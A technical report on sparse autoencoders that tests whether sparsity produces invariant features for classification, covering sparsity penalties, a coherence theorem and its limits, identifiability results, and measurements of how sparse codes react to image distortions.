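# Sparse autoencoders and the claim that they learn invariant features for classification

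## What sparse autoencoders are and what is claimed of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. It needs no labels, because the input is its own target. Researchers have used SAEs since the mid-2000s to turn images into features for classifiers, and since 2023 to decompose the internal activations of large language models. In both cases, they have claimed that the features are invariant, meaning that a feature's response stays the same when the input changes in ways that do not matter, such as when an object in a photograph shifts a few pixels or someone rewords a sentence. They argue that this invariance makes the features good inputs for a classifier.

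### Encoder, decoder and a limit on the code

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an input vector $x$ into a list of hidden activations $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the vectors $d_i$ and the offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small on average over the data. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit in an SAE is called a *feature* and is interpreted as a detector of something in the input. Its *dictionary element* $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The list $z$ is the *sparse code*, and the features with non-zero values for a given input are that input's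 *active set*.

*Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, uses an image of 10 by 10 pixels to explain why it can be useful to train a network to copy its input. If the network has 50 hidden units for the 100 pixels, it has to compress the image. It would do badly if the pixels were independent random numbers, but pixels in real images are correlated, and a network that finds the correlations can reconstruct the image from half as many numbers.

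An autoencoder with more hidden units than inputs has an *overcomplete* code. It can copy each pixel into its own unit and reconstruct the image perfectly without learning anything about images. The code therefore needs a limit other than the number of units, and an SAE limits how many units are active at once.

Keeping the code small would avoid the problem, so an overcomplete code needs a reason. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, a 2006 paper by Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, gave two reasons that are still repeated. First, a flat boundary is more likely to separate one image category from another in a space with many dimensions. Second, a sparse code describes an image as a sum of a few parts. After training on handwritten digits, their system had features that looked like pen strokes, and it could rebuild most digits by adding a few of them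 together.

### Four ways to make the code sparse

Ng's notes use a penalty on average activity. Let $\hat\rho_j$ be the mean activation of unit $j$ over the whole training set, with activations between 0 and 1, and let $\rho$ be a small target such as 0.05. The training loss gains the term

$$\beta \sum_j \left[\rho \log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets its weight. The term is zero when every unit hits its target and grows as units drift away from it. The weakness is that it constrains each unit across inputs and says nothing about any single input, as Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out. Take 1,000 units and a target of 0.05. If one input in twenty switched all 1,000 units fully on and the other nineteen switched on none, every unit would average exactly 0.05 and the penalty would be zero, though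 no one would call the code for that one input sparse.

An L1 penalty works on each input separately. It charges for the total size of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* with this loss. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every dictionary element would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features, so they fixed the length of the dictionary elements. The penalty also makes features too weak, which is harder to fix. If a single feature with a unit-length element should have strength $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, however long the training runs.

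The TopK (or k-sparse) autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey has no penalty. It computes every hidden activation, keeps the $k$ largest, sets the rest to zero, and backpropagates the reconstruction error only through the ones it kept. This sets sparsity directly, without tuning $\lambda$. A decade later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted the method for language models at OpenAI, partly because it avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. Its drawback is that every input gets the same number of active units, however much the input contains. BatchTopK, a variant reviewed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), relaxes this by setting one total for a batch of inputs.

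Learned thresholds are the fourth approach. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from an observation about the encoder: its raw output for a feature is often slightly above zero even when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets these false alarms through. Lowering the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ silences them but also weakens the feature when it is really there. Their JumpReLU function gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$ instead:

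$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Below $\theta$ the feature is off, and above it the value passes through unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, the L0 "norm". That number changes in jumps, so for any one input a tiny change in the threshold almost never changes the loss, and ordinary gradient descent cannot learn the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the loss changes on average, using the inputs whose raw activations fall close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features.

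### From pixels to the insides of models

Between about 2006 and 2014, SAEs were mostly trained on image pixels. In Ng's notes, an SAE with 100 hidden units trained on 10-by-10 patches of natural images learns to detect edges at various positions and angles. Ranzato and colleagues got similar results with 200 units and 12-by-12 patches. Labelled images were scarce and researchers were spending years designing features by hand, so a method that found usable features in unlabelled data was attractive, even though Ng conceded that a plain SAE could not by itself match the best hand-designed features in computer vision.

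The SAEs that appeared from 2023 on instead take their input from a trained language model. Researchers run text through the model, record the vector of activations at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and train the SAE to reconstruct those vectors. They do this because models appear to store more concepts than they have neurons, a condition known as superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. When concepts rarely occur together, a network can give them overlapping directions and tolerate occasional interference, so single neurons come to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use an SAE with many more features than the layer has dimensions to try to recover the individual directions.

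It is uncertain how far the toy result carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged, but the use of SAEs spread quickly. Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia models whose activation vectors had 512 and 1,024 entries. Less than a year later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

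Most of this newer work aims instead to understand the model, and classification returned as a way to check the features. Gao and colleagues, for example, put together 61 two-way classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and language, and tested whether any single feature could solve each one. They reasoned that a good SAE should contain features for properties that a model obviously represents.

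The change of input also makes it harder to tell whether an SAE produced the invariance in its features. An SAE on pixels receives the raw image, so any invariance in its features comes from the SAE. An SAE on activations receives input that a large network has already processed. If one of its features keeps firing when someone rewords a sentence, the language model may be entirely responsible for representing the two wordings similarly. An SAE's features can also lack invariance because the network does. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, note that a model that is not rotation-invariant has different activations for an image and its rotated copy, and that an ordinary SAE then needs different dictionary elements for the same object at different angles.

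### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

*Nuisance variation* is a change in the input that does not change the correct answer to the classification task, so what counts as nuisance depends on the task. Turning an image upside down is nuisance variation when the task is to recognize cups, but not when it is to read digits, because a 6 becomes a 9. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example from language processing. A system that searches documents by meaning does better when its vectors contain no information about a text's language, but someone steering a model to answer in French needs that information.

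Erdogan and Lucic state the two formal definitions that matter here. Let $g$ be a transformation, such as a rotation by 90 degrees, and let $f$ be a feature or a whole code. Then $f$ is *invariant* to $g$ if

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

for every input $x$, and *equivariant* if

$$f(gx) = g f(x),$$

which means that transforming the input changes the representation in a corresponding, predictable way. Real features meet either condition only approximately.

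For example, an image feature that responds to faces is invariant to rotation if it responds as strongly to a tilted face as to an upright one. A group of features that each respond to a face at one particular angle is equivariant, because tilting the picture moves the activity from one feature to its neighbour. *Selectivity* is the further requirement that the face feature not respond to pictures without faces.

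A classifier that sorts customer messages might have a feature for complaints about late delivery. If the feature is invariant, it responds equally to "My parcel never came" and "The package still hasn't shown up", even though they share no words. If it is selective, it stays off for "My parcel came early", which shares three words with the first complaint. If someone translates the complaint into French, a code could behave equivariantly by switching its English-text feature off and its French-text feature on while the complaint feature stays the same. Whether a feature *should* be invariant to rewording depends on what it detects. A feature for the word "parcel" should turn off when a message says "package" instead.

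Selectivity has to be part of the definition because a feature can be perfectly invariant and carry no information. A feature that has the value 3 for every input satisfies $f(gx) = f(x) = 3$ for every transformation $g$, but a classifier that multiplies it by a weight $w$ only adds $3w$ to the score of every input, which a constant offset could do just as well. A feature that is always zero is also invariant and uninformative, and such features are common. Gao and colleagues found that without special measures up to 90 percent of the features in their SAEs went dead during training, meaning that they no longer fired over millions of tokens. Averaging raw invariance over all the features of such an SAE would give an excellent score to a mostly useless dictionary.

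Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, set a separate threshold for each hidden unit so that it fired on about one percent of random inputs, then tested how well its response held up under transformation. They also describe a tension between selectivity and robustness. For example, a feature that fires only for one exact photograph is maximally selective but has no invariance.

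Invariance is also in tension with the autoencoder's own objective. Ranzato, in *research projects*, an overview of his work, describes a network that detects bars in an image. The largest response of a bar detector over all positions does not change when the bar moves. But the decoder cannot redraw the bar without its position, so the network has to store the position separately. Training for reconstruction therefore encourages the code to keep nuisance variation such as position. At best, an SAE will put this variation in different features from the ones a classifier needs.

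### The frozen-feature test

The standard test of whether features are good for classification dates from when sparse autoencoders were trained on pixels. Makhzani and Frey used it on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. They trained the autoencoder on images without using labels, froze it, and then trained a logistic regression on its codes for labelled images. They measured the quality of the features by that classifier's error rate on new images.

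A classifier of this kind is a *linear probe*: a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. With two classes it computes

$$s = \sum_i w_i z_i + b$$

and chooses one class if $s$ is positive and the other if it is negative. Its simplicity is deliberate. A deep network on top of the features could work out the categories by itself and leave the features little credit, whereas a probe can only weigh up what is already there. Freezing matters for the same reason. Makhzani and Frey also reported results with *fine-tuning*, in which the labels go on to adjust the encoder, but a good score there belongs to the labels as much as to the SAE.

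The code given to the probe can differ from the code used in training. Makhzani and Frey got slightly better results by keeping more than $k$ features for the probe, three times as many in their best run on digits. The probe's score also means little without a baseline. For pixels, the obvious baseline is a probe on the raw image. For SAEs on activations, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that it should be a probe on the original activations, which has access to the same information. This baseline is much harder to beat because a language model's activations already represent text very well.

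### Three claims in one sentence

The test measures classification, not invariance. Makhzani and Frey present their theoretical analysis, which leads to a theorem about dictionaries whose elements overlap little, as an explanation of why k-sparse autoencoders "achieve invariant features and consequently good classification results". That phrase contains three claims: the features are invariant, they classify well, and they classify well because they are invariant. The second claim has spread the most. Encyclopedia articles on autoencoders still state without qualification that encouraging sparsity improves classification, in words close to the opening of Makhzani and Frey's abstract.

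Features can support good classification without being invariant. For example, ten features might each detect a handwritten 7 at a different slant. None of them is invariant to slant, since each stops activating when the digit tilts past its range. A linear probe that gives all ten the same positive weight will still recognise 7s at every slant, because the weighted sum is invariant. Features can also be invariant and classify badly, as with a rotation-invariant digit detector that confuses 6s with 9s.

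Even if the features are invariant and classify well, something other than invariance may explain the accuracy. In 2006, Ranzato and colleagues proposed separability in high dimensions as an advantage of sparse codes, and this would help a linear probe whether or not any feature were invariant. Ranzato's reasons for using sparse codes include separability and robustness to noise but not invariance, which he treats as something a designer adds to a sparse coding algorithm through an extra loss term or a change to the architecture. Noise is only one kind of nuisance variation, and a mild one compared with a change in viewpoint or wording.

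Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. One can test invariance without labels by changing the input and observing whether the feature changes. The classification claim needs the frozen-feature test and a fair baseline. The claim that the features help classification because they are invariant is the hardest to test. It requires SAEs that differ in invariance but in as little else as possible, and a classifier whose accuracy follows that difference.

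## The theoretical argument that sparse codes are stable

Researchers have given four reasons why sparsity might produce features that are stable or otherwise suited to classification. Makhzani and Frey mainly argue that if dictionary elements overlap little, a small change to the input should leave the same features active. They also suggest, more briefly, that limiting the code to $k$ active features should leave little room for irrelevant detail. Older work on sparse coding argues that spreading inputs over many units makes classes easier to separate with a linear boundary. The newest reason applies to SAEs trained on model activations. If an SAE separates superposed concepts, each concept gets its own feature, which should not respond to other content in the text.

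### Makhzani and Frey's theorem

Makhzani and Frey backed only the geometric reason with a theorem. They start from *sparse coding*, an older method that takes a known dictionary and an input $x$ and looks for a few elements whose weighted sum is $x$. One algorithm for this, iterative thresholding with inversion, alternates between guessing the active set and fitting the weights. It guesses the active set by taking the inner product of $x$ with every dictionary element and keeping the $k$ largest. Then it finds the weights that best rebuild $x$ from those $k$ elements, and uses the unexplained part of $x$ to improve the guess.

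If all the elements were at right angles, the first guess would always be correct. In an overcomplete dictionary some elements must overlap, so each inner product contains the feature's own strength plus interference from the other active elements. Further rounds of the algorithm reduce this interference, but the k-sparse autoencoder's encoder makes only the first guess, and a gradient step adjusts the strengths and the dictionary together. The method therefore works as sparse coding only when one guess is enough.

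The theorem gives a condition for this in terms of the dictionary's *coherence*, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length elements:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j\rangle|$$

Coherence is 0 when all elements are at right angles and 1 when the dictionary contains the same element twice. Suppose that the input is exactly $x = \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j d_j$, with positive strengths in descending order, $z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_k$. Theorem 3.1 states that if

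$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

then the $k$ largest inner products pick out exactly the true active set.

The proof takes two lines. Let $y_i = \langle d_i, x\rangle$. For a feature that is truly active,

$$y_i = z_i + \sum_{j \le k,\, j \ne i} \langle d_i, d_j\rangle z_j \;\ge\; z_k - k\mu z_1,$$

because each interfering term takes away at most $\mu z_1$. For an inactive feature there is only interference, so $y_i \le k\mu z_1$. The condition makes the lower limit for active features at least as large as the upper limit for inactive ones.

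For example, suppose three features are active, each with strength 1. If $\mu = 0.1$, every active feature scores at least 0.8 and every inactive one at most 0.3. If $\mu = 0.3$, an active feature can score as low as 0.4 and an inactive one as high as 0.9, so the encoder may select the wrong features.

Makhzani and Frey argue that if the dictionary is incoherent enough, only one sparse combination of its elements can come within a certain distance of the input. Noise, translation or rotation would then leave the features roughly unchanged, and they conclude that "incoherency of the dictionary is a measure of invariance and stability of the features".

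The paper credits Donoho and Elad (2003), *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, with the result that the sparsest code is unique if $k \le 1 + 1/\mu$. This bound is too large by a factor of two. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in their review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give the condition as $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. The quantity $1 + 1/\mu$ is a lower bound on the number of dictionary elements that can cancel each other out. If two codes with $k$ active features each rebuild the same input, their difference is a combination of up to $2k$ elements that sums to zero, so $k$ must be less than half this bound to guarantee uniqueness.

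A dictionary in four dimensions shows that the factor of $\tfrac12$ in the bound is needed. It consists of the four coordinate directions and the four orthogonal vectors $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$. Its coherence is $\tfrac12$, so $1 + 1/\mu = 3$. The input $(1,1,0,0)$ has two codes that use two features each and share none. It is the sum of the first two coordinate directions, and also the sum of $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$.

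### Shifts and rotations are not small noise

Even with the corrected condition, the argument does not establish the conclusion that Makhzani and Frey want. Theorem 3.1 concerns a single input that is exactly a sum of $k$ dictionary elements. It does not compare the codes of two inputs, and neither its statement nor its proof involves translation or rotation.

A dictionary of two orthogonal elements shows the gap. It has $\mu = 0$, which satisfies every condition above. Let $k = 1$. An input of length 1 at 44 degrees from the first element has inner products of 0.719 and 0.695 with the two elements, so the encoder keeps the first feature. At 46 degrees the values swap and it keeps the second, so a two-degree rotation replaces the whole active set. This does not violate the theorem, because neither input is a multiple of a single element, but real images are not exact sums of $k$ elements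 either.

Incoherence does buy a weaker kind of stability, and Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, worked out how much. Suppose that a clean input $x_0 = Dz_0$, where $D$ is the matrix of dictionary elements, has $k$ active features, and that we observe it with added noise of length at most $\varepsilon$. Let $z$ be the sparsest code that rebuilds the observation to within $\varepsilon$. Then $D(z - z_0)$ has length at most $2\varepsilon$, and since $z - z_0$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, low coherence prevents $D$ from shrinking it much. The result is

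$$\|z - z_0\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - (2k-1)\mu}}$$

so the error in the code is at most proportional to the noise. Donoho and colleagues also found conditions under which the recovered code uses only features from the true active set, though it may miss some of them. Their simulations came out far better than the bounds.

These results apply to methods that search for a code separately for each input, not to an encoder that computes the code in a single pass. They are also weak when $\varepsilon$ is large, and shifting an image can make it large. For example, if a vertical stroke one pixel wide on a black background moves one pixel to the side, the old and new images look nearly identical to a person but have no lit pixel in common. They are as far apart in pixel space as two unrelated strokes, and the norm of their difference is about 1.4 times the norm of either image. Even with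 $\mu = 0$, the bound then permits a new code that shares no feature with the old one.

### Inferring coherence from successful training

Makhzani and Frey inferred that the dictionaries they trained had low coherence, but did not report the coherence itself. They reason that as the reconstruction error goes to zero, the encoder must be finding the right active set, so the learned dictionary "must be sufficiently incoherent".

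This reasoning assumes the converse of the theorem, but low coherence is sufficient for the encoder to succeed, not necessary. Suppose two dictionary elements have an inner product of 0.9, and every input is a positive multiple of one or the other. With $k = 1$, an input $a\,d_1$ has inner products $a$ and $0.9a$ with the two elements, so the encoder always chooses correctly and the reconstruction is perfect. Yet $k\mu = 0.9$, well over the limit of 0.5. The encoder succeeds because the two similar elements never occur together in the data.

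### A floor under the coherence

There is a more basic problem, which needs no trained network to check. $N$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions cannot all be nearly at right angles if $N$ is larger than $n$. The Welch bound, which Bruckstein and colleagues include in their review, gives the lowest coherence that any such dictionary can have:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

The condition in Theorem 3.1 is easiest to satisfy when all active features are equally strong, so that $z_k/z_1 = 1$ and the condition becomes $\mu \le 1/(2k)$. Makhzani and Frey do not compare this limit with the Welch bound. The comparison below is this report's own calculation, using the published settings of their best runs on NORB (photographs of toys) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

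| Dataset | Features $N$ | Input size $n$ | Active $k$ | Highest $\mu$ the theorem allows | Lowest $\mu$ possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORB | 4,000 | 2,048 | 150 | 0.0033 | 0.015 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 784 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The theorem cannot apply to NORB, whatever dictionary the training produced, because the lowest possible coherence is more than four times the highest permitted. With 4,000 features on inputs of that size, the theorem could cover at most 32 active features. To cover 150, the dictionary would have to shrink to about 2,095 elements, barely more than the number of input dimensions. The uniqueness condition also fails, even in the generous form that Makhzani and Frey quote, because $1 + 1/\mu$ is at most 65 with 4,000 features.

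At the MNIST settings, the theorem could apply only if the dictionary elements were spaced almost perfectly evenly and the weakest active feature had at least 83 percent of the strength of the strongest. It would be surprising if a dictionary trained on pen strokes came close to meeting either condition. The probe on MNIST also used $3k$ features, so two thirds of them would lie outside the true active set even if the theorem applied.

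The theorem is more restrictive for SAEs on language models, because they are wider relative to their input. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 2,048 features on 512-entry activations from a layer of a small Pythia model. By the same calculation, the theorem could cover at most 13 active features at that size. Learned dictionaries can also be much more coherent than the floor. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) cite earlier work showing that these dictionaries often contain an element and its near opposite, which puts $\mu$ close to 1.

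### Recovery on average

The encoder can still work when it doesn't meet the sufficient condition in Theorem 3.1. The theorem assumes the worst case, where every overlap is as large as the largest one and all the interference pushes in the harmful direction, but usually some of the interference cancels.

Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, analysed the same one-guess procedure, except that it ranks the inner products by absolute value. They let the active set and the sizes of the strengths be arbitrary but drew the signs at random. A sum of $k$ interfering terms with random signs typically grows like $\sqrt{k}$ rather than $k$, so they could show that recovery is likely as long as $k\mu^2 \log N$ is small compared with $z_k^2/z_1^2$. The number of active features can therefore grow almost in proportion to the input dimension, whereas the worst-case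 theorem lets it grow only with the square root of the dimension.

Schnass and Vandergheynst checked this with dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases. At 2,048 dimensions such a dictionary has 4,096 elements, nearly the same shape as the NORB dictionary, and a coherence of about 0.031. Theorem 3.1 would cover 16 active elements. The average-case formula, with a constant they chose to match their simulations, raises the limit to about 74, which is a large gain but still short of 150. With the constant they proved, the bound on the failure probability at the NORB settings is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

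Later papers relax these assumptions. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) proves that thresholding still finds the active set with high probability when the dictionary is only approximately right, provided the true active sets are uniformly random. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extends the average-case result to data where some dictionary elements are active more often than others.

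Much of this may not carry over to SAEs. The proof that interference cancels assumes that activations have random signs, but in most SAEs they are never negative. The interference could still cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative, but Schnass and Vandergheynst's proof does not cover that case. These results also concern only whether the encoder finds the right features for an input that really is a sparse sum. None of them compares the code of an input with the code of a distorted copy.

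### Limited capacity and many units

Makhzani and Frey make the capacity argument in a single sentence, describing selecting the $k$ largest activations as a regularizer that stops the network from using too many hidden units. Extended to invariance, the argument is that a code with few active features must leave something out, and that it leaves out nuisance variation.

Sparsity does limit capacity. Makhzani and Frey trained dictionaries of 1,000 features on MNIST with different values of $k$. At $k = 100$ the features were small local marks, at $k = 40$ they were longer strokes, and at $k = 10$ they were so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts. But the reconstruction error determines what is left out, and this error does not depend on the class labels. Suppose that an input consists of a brightness pattern of strength 3 and, at right angles to it, a mark of strength 1 that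 determines its class. With $k = 1$, keeping the brightness leaves a squared error of 1 and keeping the mark leaves 9, so training favours the brightness. Because limited capacity removes the weakest variation, it helps a classifier when the nuisance is weak, as with faint pixel noise, and hurts when the nuisance is the strongest thing in the image.

The argument about many units is stronger, but it concerns separability, not invariance. Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the task is to detect values between 0.4 and 0.6. No single cut-off can do this. If three units replace the number, one active below 0.4, one between 0.4 and 0.6 and one above 0.6, a linear probe needs only the middle unit. If the range were divided into a hundred units instead, the task would remain easy, but each unit would be more sensitive to small changes in the input. Extra units also make it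 easier to fit meaningless labels, since a linear classifier with as many independent features as training examples can fit any labels, including random ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues state this idea most precisely for language models. Under superposition, a layer's activations are a compressed projection of a larger space of concepts. A boundary that is flat in the larger space can become curved after the projection, so a linear probe on the activations may miss it even though the concepts are stored linearly. By the figures they cite, when 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. A sparse code could therefore make a class linearly separable even when it is not separable in the raw activations,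 as long as the code's features match the concepts.

### When SAEs recover the true features

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument from unmixing with a sentence from which a model should predict the word "burglary". At some layer, the model's activation vector is a sum of a direction for "muddy footprint" and a direction for "broken window", each with a positive strength. If an SAE recovers the two directions, the footprint feature should have the same value whether or not the text mentions a window. This invariance to other content is useful to a classifier, but invariance to rewording still depends on how the language model represents different phrasings.

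Chen and colleagues assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few unknown directions with non-negative strengths. They prove that their training algorithm, which adjusts each feature's offset so that the feature fires at a suitable rate, recovers all the directions when the data follow their statistical model. They tested a practical version on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The guarantee does not extend to L1 or TopK training, and they note that TopK can learn quite different features when only the random starting point changes.

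Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ordinary reconstruction training and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, concepts occur independently, and each is absent with probability $S$. The SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They prove that it fully recovers the concepts as $S$ approaches 1, when almost every input contains at most one concept, but it generally does not otherwise.

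One of their examples stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, so the activation vector is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the SAE's code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. That code reconstructs the activation vector perfectly, though it gives the second concept a fifth of its true strength and omits the third. It follows that the second feature is not invariant to the third concept. If the third concept is removed from the input and the second is unchanged, the second feature jumps from 0.2 to 1.0, and a classifier that relies on it would react to the change.

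Independence is a convenient assumption, but real concepts violate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no training based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. A second common assumption is that each concept is a single straight direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites work on a counting task in which the model represents a quantity along a curve, and the SAE covers the curve with many separate elements. Different features become active as the quantity changes, so a nuisance quantity stored this way would keep changing the active set. An SAE can still reconstruct well under these conditions, and making it wider only adds candidate features without helping to identify the model's own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*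 (2026) derives constraints that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming that sparse concepts generated the data.

Simulations suggest that the hard part of recovering concepts is learning the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 known concepts. Given the true dictionary, an iterative search recovered the concepts' strengths with a correlation of at least 0.95 to the true values for every number of concepts. SAEs learned dictionary elements that pointed in substantially wrong directions, and replacing an SAE's encoder with the iterative search while keeping its dictionary made little difference. A slower, classical method of learning the dictionary did well with a few hundred concepts, but its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000.

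Nelson and colleagues avoid assumptions about true concepts altogether. They ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data end up with the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough for this. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every element has a rival that reconstructs equally well and activates different features on some inputs. The codes become nearly unique if two conditions hold. No two features may always occur together, and the dictionary must roughly preserve lengths:

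$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \le \|Dv\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|^2$$

This second condition is related to low coherence, but Nelson and colleagues require it only for vectors $v$ built from the features of two codes that occur in the data. It is therefore much easier to satisfy than a limit on how similar any two dictionary elements can be, and they found that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy it.

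Agreement between training runs is not the same as stability under changes to the input, and two SAEs could agree perfectly on features that both change when an image moves. But the length condition does have a consequence for inputs. If $x$ and $x'$ have codes $z$ and $z'$ and reconstruction errors of length $r$ and $r'$, then

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{\|x - x'\| + r + r'}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

Nearby inputs get nearby codes when the reconstruction is good, but large reconstruction errors $r$ and $r'$ allow the codes to be far apart. This happened between 44 and 46 degrees, where the inputs were only 0.035 apart and the codes were 1.02 apart, with each reconstruction off by about 0.69.

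## Sparse codes can exaggerate small distortions

Stability theorems limit how much a sparse code can change, but they do not measure how much it actually changes when an image is distorted. Luther and Seung made the most direct measurement in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022), before researchers began training SAEs on language models. They found that a slight warp of a handwritten digit changes its sparse code more than a step towards a different digit does.

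### Warps, swaps and noise

Luther and Seung used classical sparse coding, which has no encoder. For each image $x$, an iterative search finds the code $r$ that minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty $\lambda\|r\|_1$. The dictionary elements have unit length, and the entries of $r$ may be negative. They learned a dictionary of 784 elements, one for every pixel in an MNIST image, from 50,000 training digits. Then they froze the dictionary and continued the search for about 200,000 steps, until the codes were almost exactly optimal. They did this for five values of $\lambda$ between 0.03 and 3. The elements looked like spots and short strokes at the lowest value and like whole digits at the highest.

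They defined the sensitivity of a code to a tiny change in the image as $\|\Delta r\|/\|\Delta x\|$, the size of the change in the code divided by the size of the change in the image. If the pixels are the representation, this ratio is 1 for every kind of change, so any difference between kinds of change must come from the code.

They compared three kinds:

- Noise adds an independent random number to each pixel.
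- A warp bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. The displacements were about a quarter of a pixel at the points of a 5-by-5 grid, with smooth interpolation in between, so a person would notice them only by comparing two versions closely.
- A swap subtracts the image and adds another one chosen at random, usually a different digit. Because the measurement uses tiny changes, it captures the first small step from one digit towards the other.

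A digit classifier should react more to swaps than to warps. Over 4,000 samples, the sparse codes reacted most to warps, less to swaps and least to noise. They reacted more to warps than to swaps at all five values of $\lambda$, most clearly at the middle three. For comparison, Luther and Seung trained a small network with labels. Its hidden layer, which also had 784 units, reacted less to warps than to swaps, although the training included no warped images. They report that larger changes gave similar results but did not publish those data.

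Makhzani and Frey expected an incoherent dictionary to keep features stable under noise, translation and rotation. On MNIST, sparse codes are robust to noise but not to warps, which resemble small local translations.

### Why overlap exaggerates a shift

The explanation starts from the fact that a sparse code is locally linear. Let $D_+$ be the matrix of active elements for an image, $r_+$ their strengths and $s_+$ the signs of those strengths. At the optimum, the slope of the objective with respect to each active strength is zero, which gives

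$$r_+ = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1}(D_+^\top x - \lambda s_+).$$

A small enough change to the image leaves the active set and the signs as they were, unless a feature happens to sit exactly at its threshold. The term with $\lambda$ then stays constant and drops out of the difference:

$$\Delta r_+ = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1} D_+^\top \Delta x.$$

Suppose that the change adds a little of one active element, $\Delta x = \varepsilon d_1$. The first strength rises by $\varepsilon$, nothing else changes, and the sensitivity is 1. Now suppose that the change adds a little of one element and removes as much of another, $\Delta x = \varepsilon(d_1 - d_2)$. The first strength rises by $\varepsilon$ and the second falls by $\varepsilon$, so the code moves by $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. The image moves by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2\,d_1\cdot d_2}$, because both elements have length 1. Dividing gives

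$$\frac{\|\Delta r\|}{\|\Delta x\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - d_1\cdot d_2}}.$$

The more two dictionary elements overlap, the less the image changes when one replaces the other, but the code changes by the same amount. The ratio of code change to image change grows without limit as the overlap approaches 1.

This becomes a problem for recognition because overlapping elements in a learned dictionary tend to be the same stroke in slightly different positions, so swapping one for another moves the stroke. In the MNIST dictionary, the differences between highly overlapping elements looked like displacements. Luther and Seung checked this with a score that is 1 for a pattern that only adds ink and 0 for one that adds as much as it removes. Over ten such pairs, the elements averaged 0.66 and their differences averaged 0.09.

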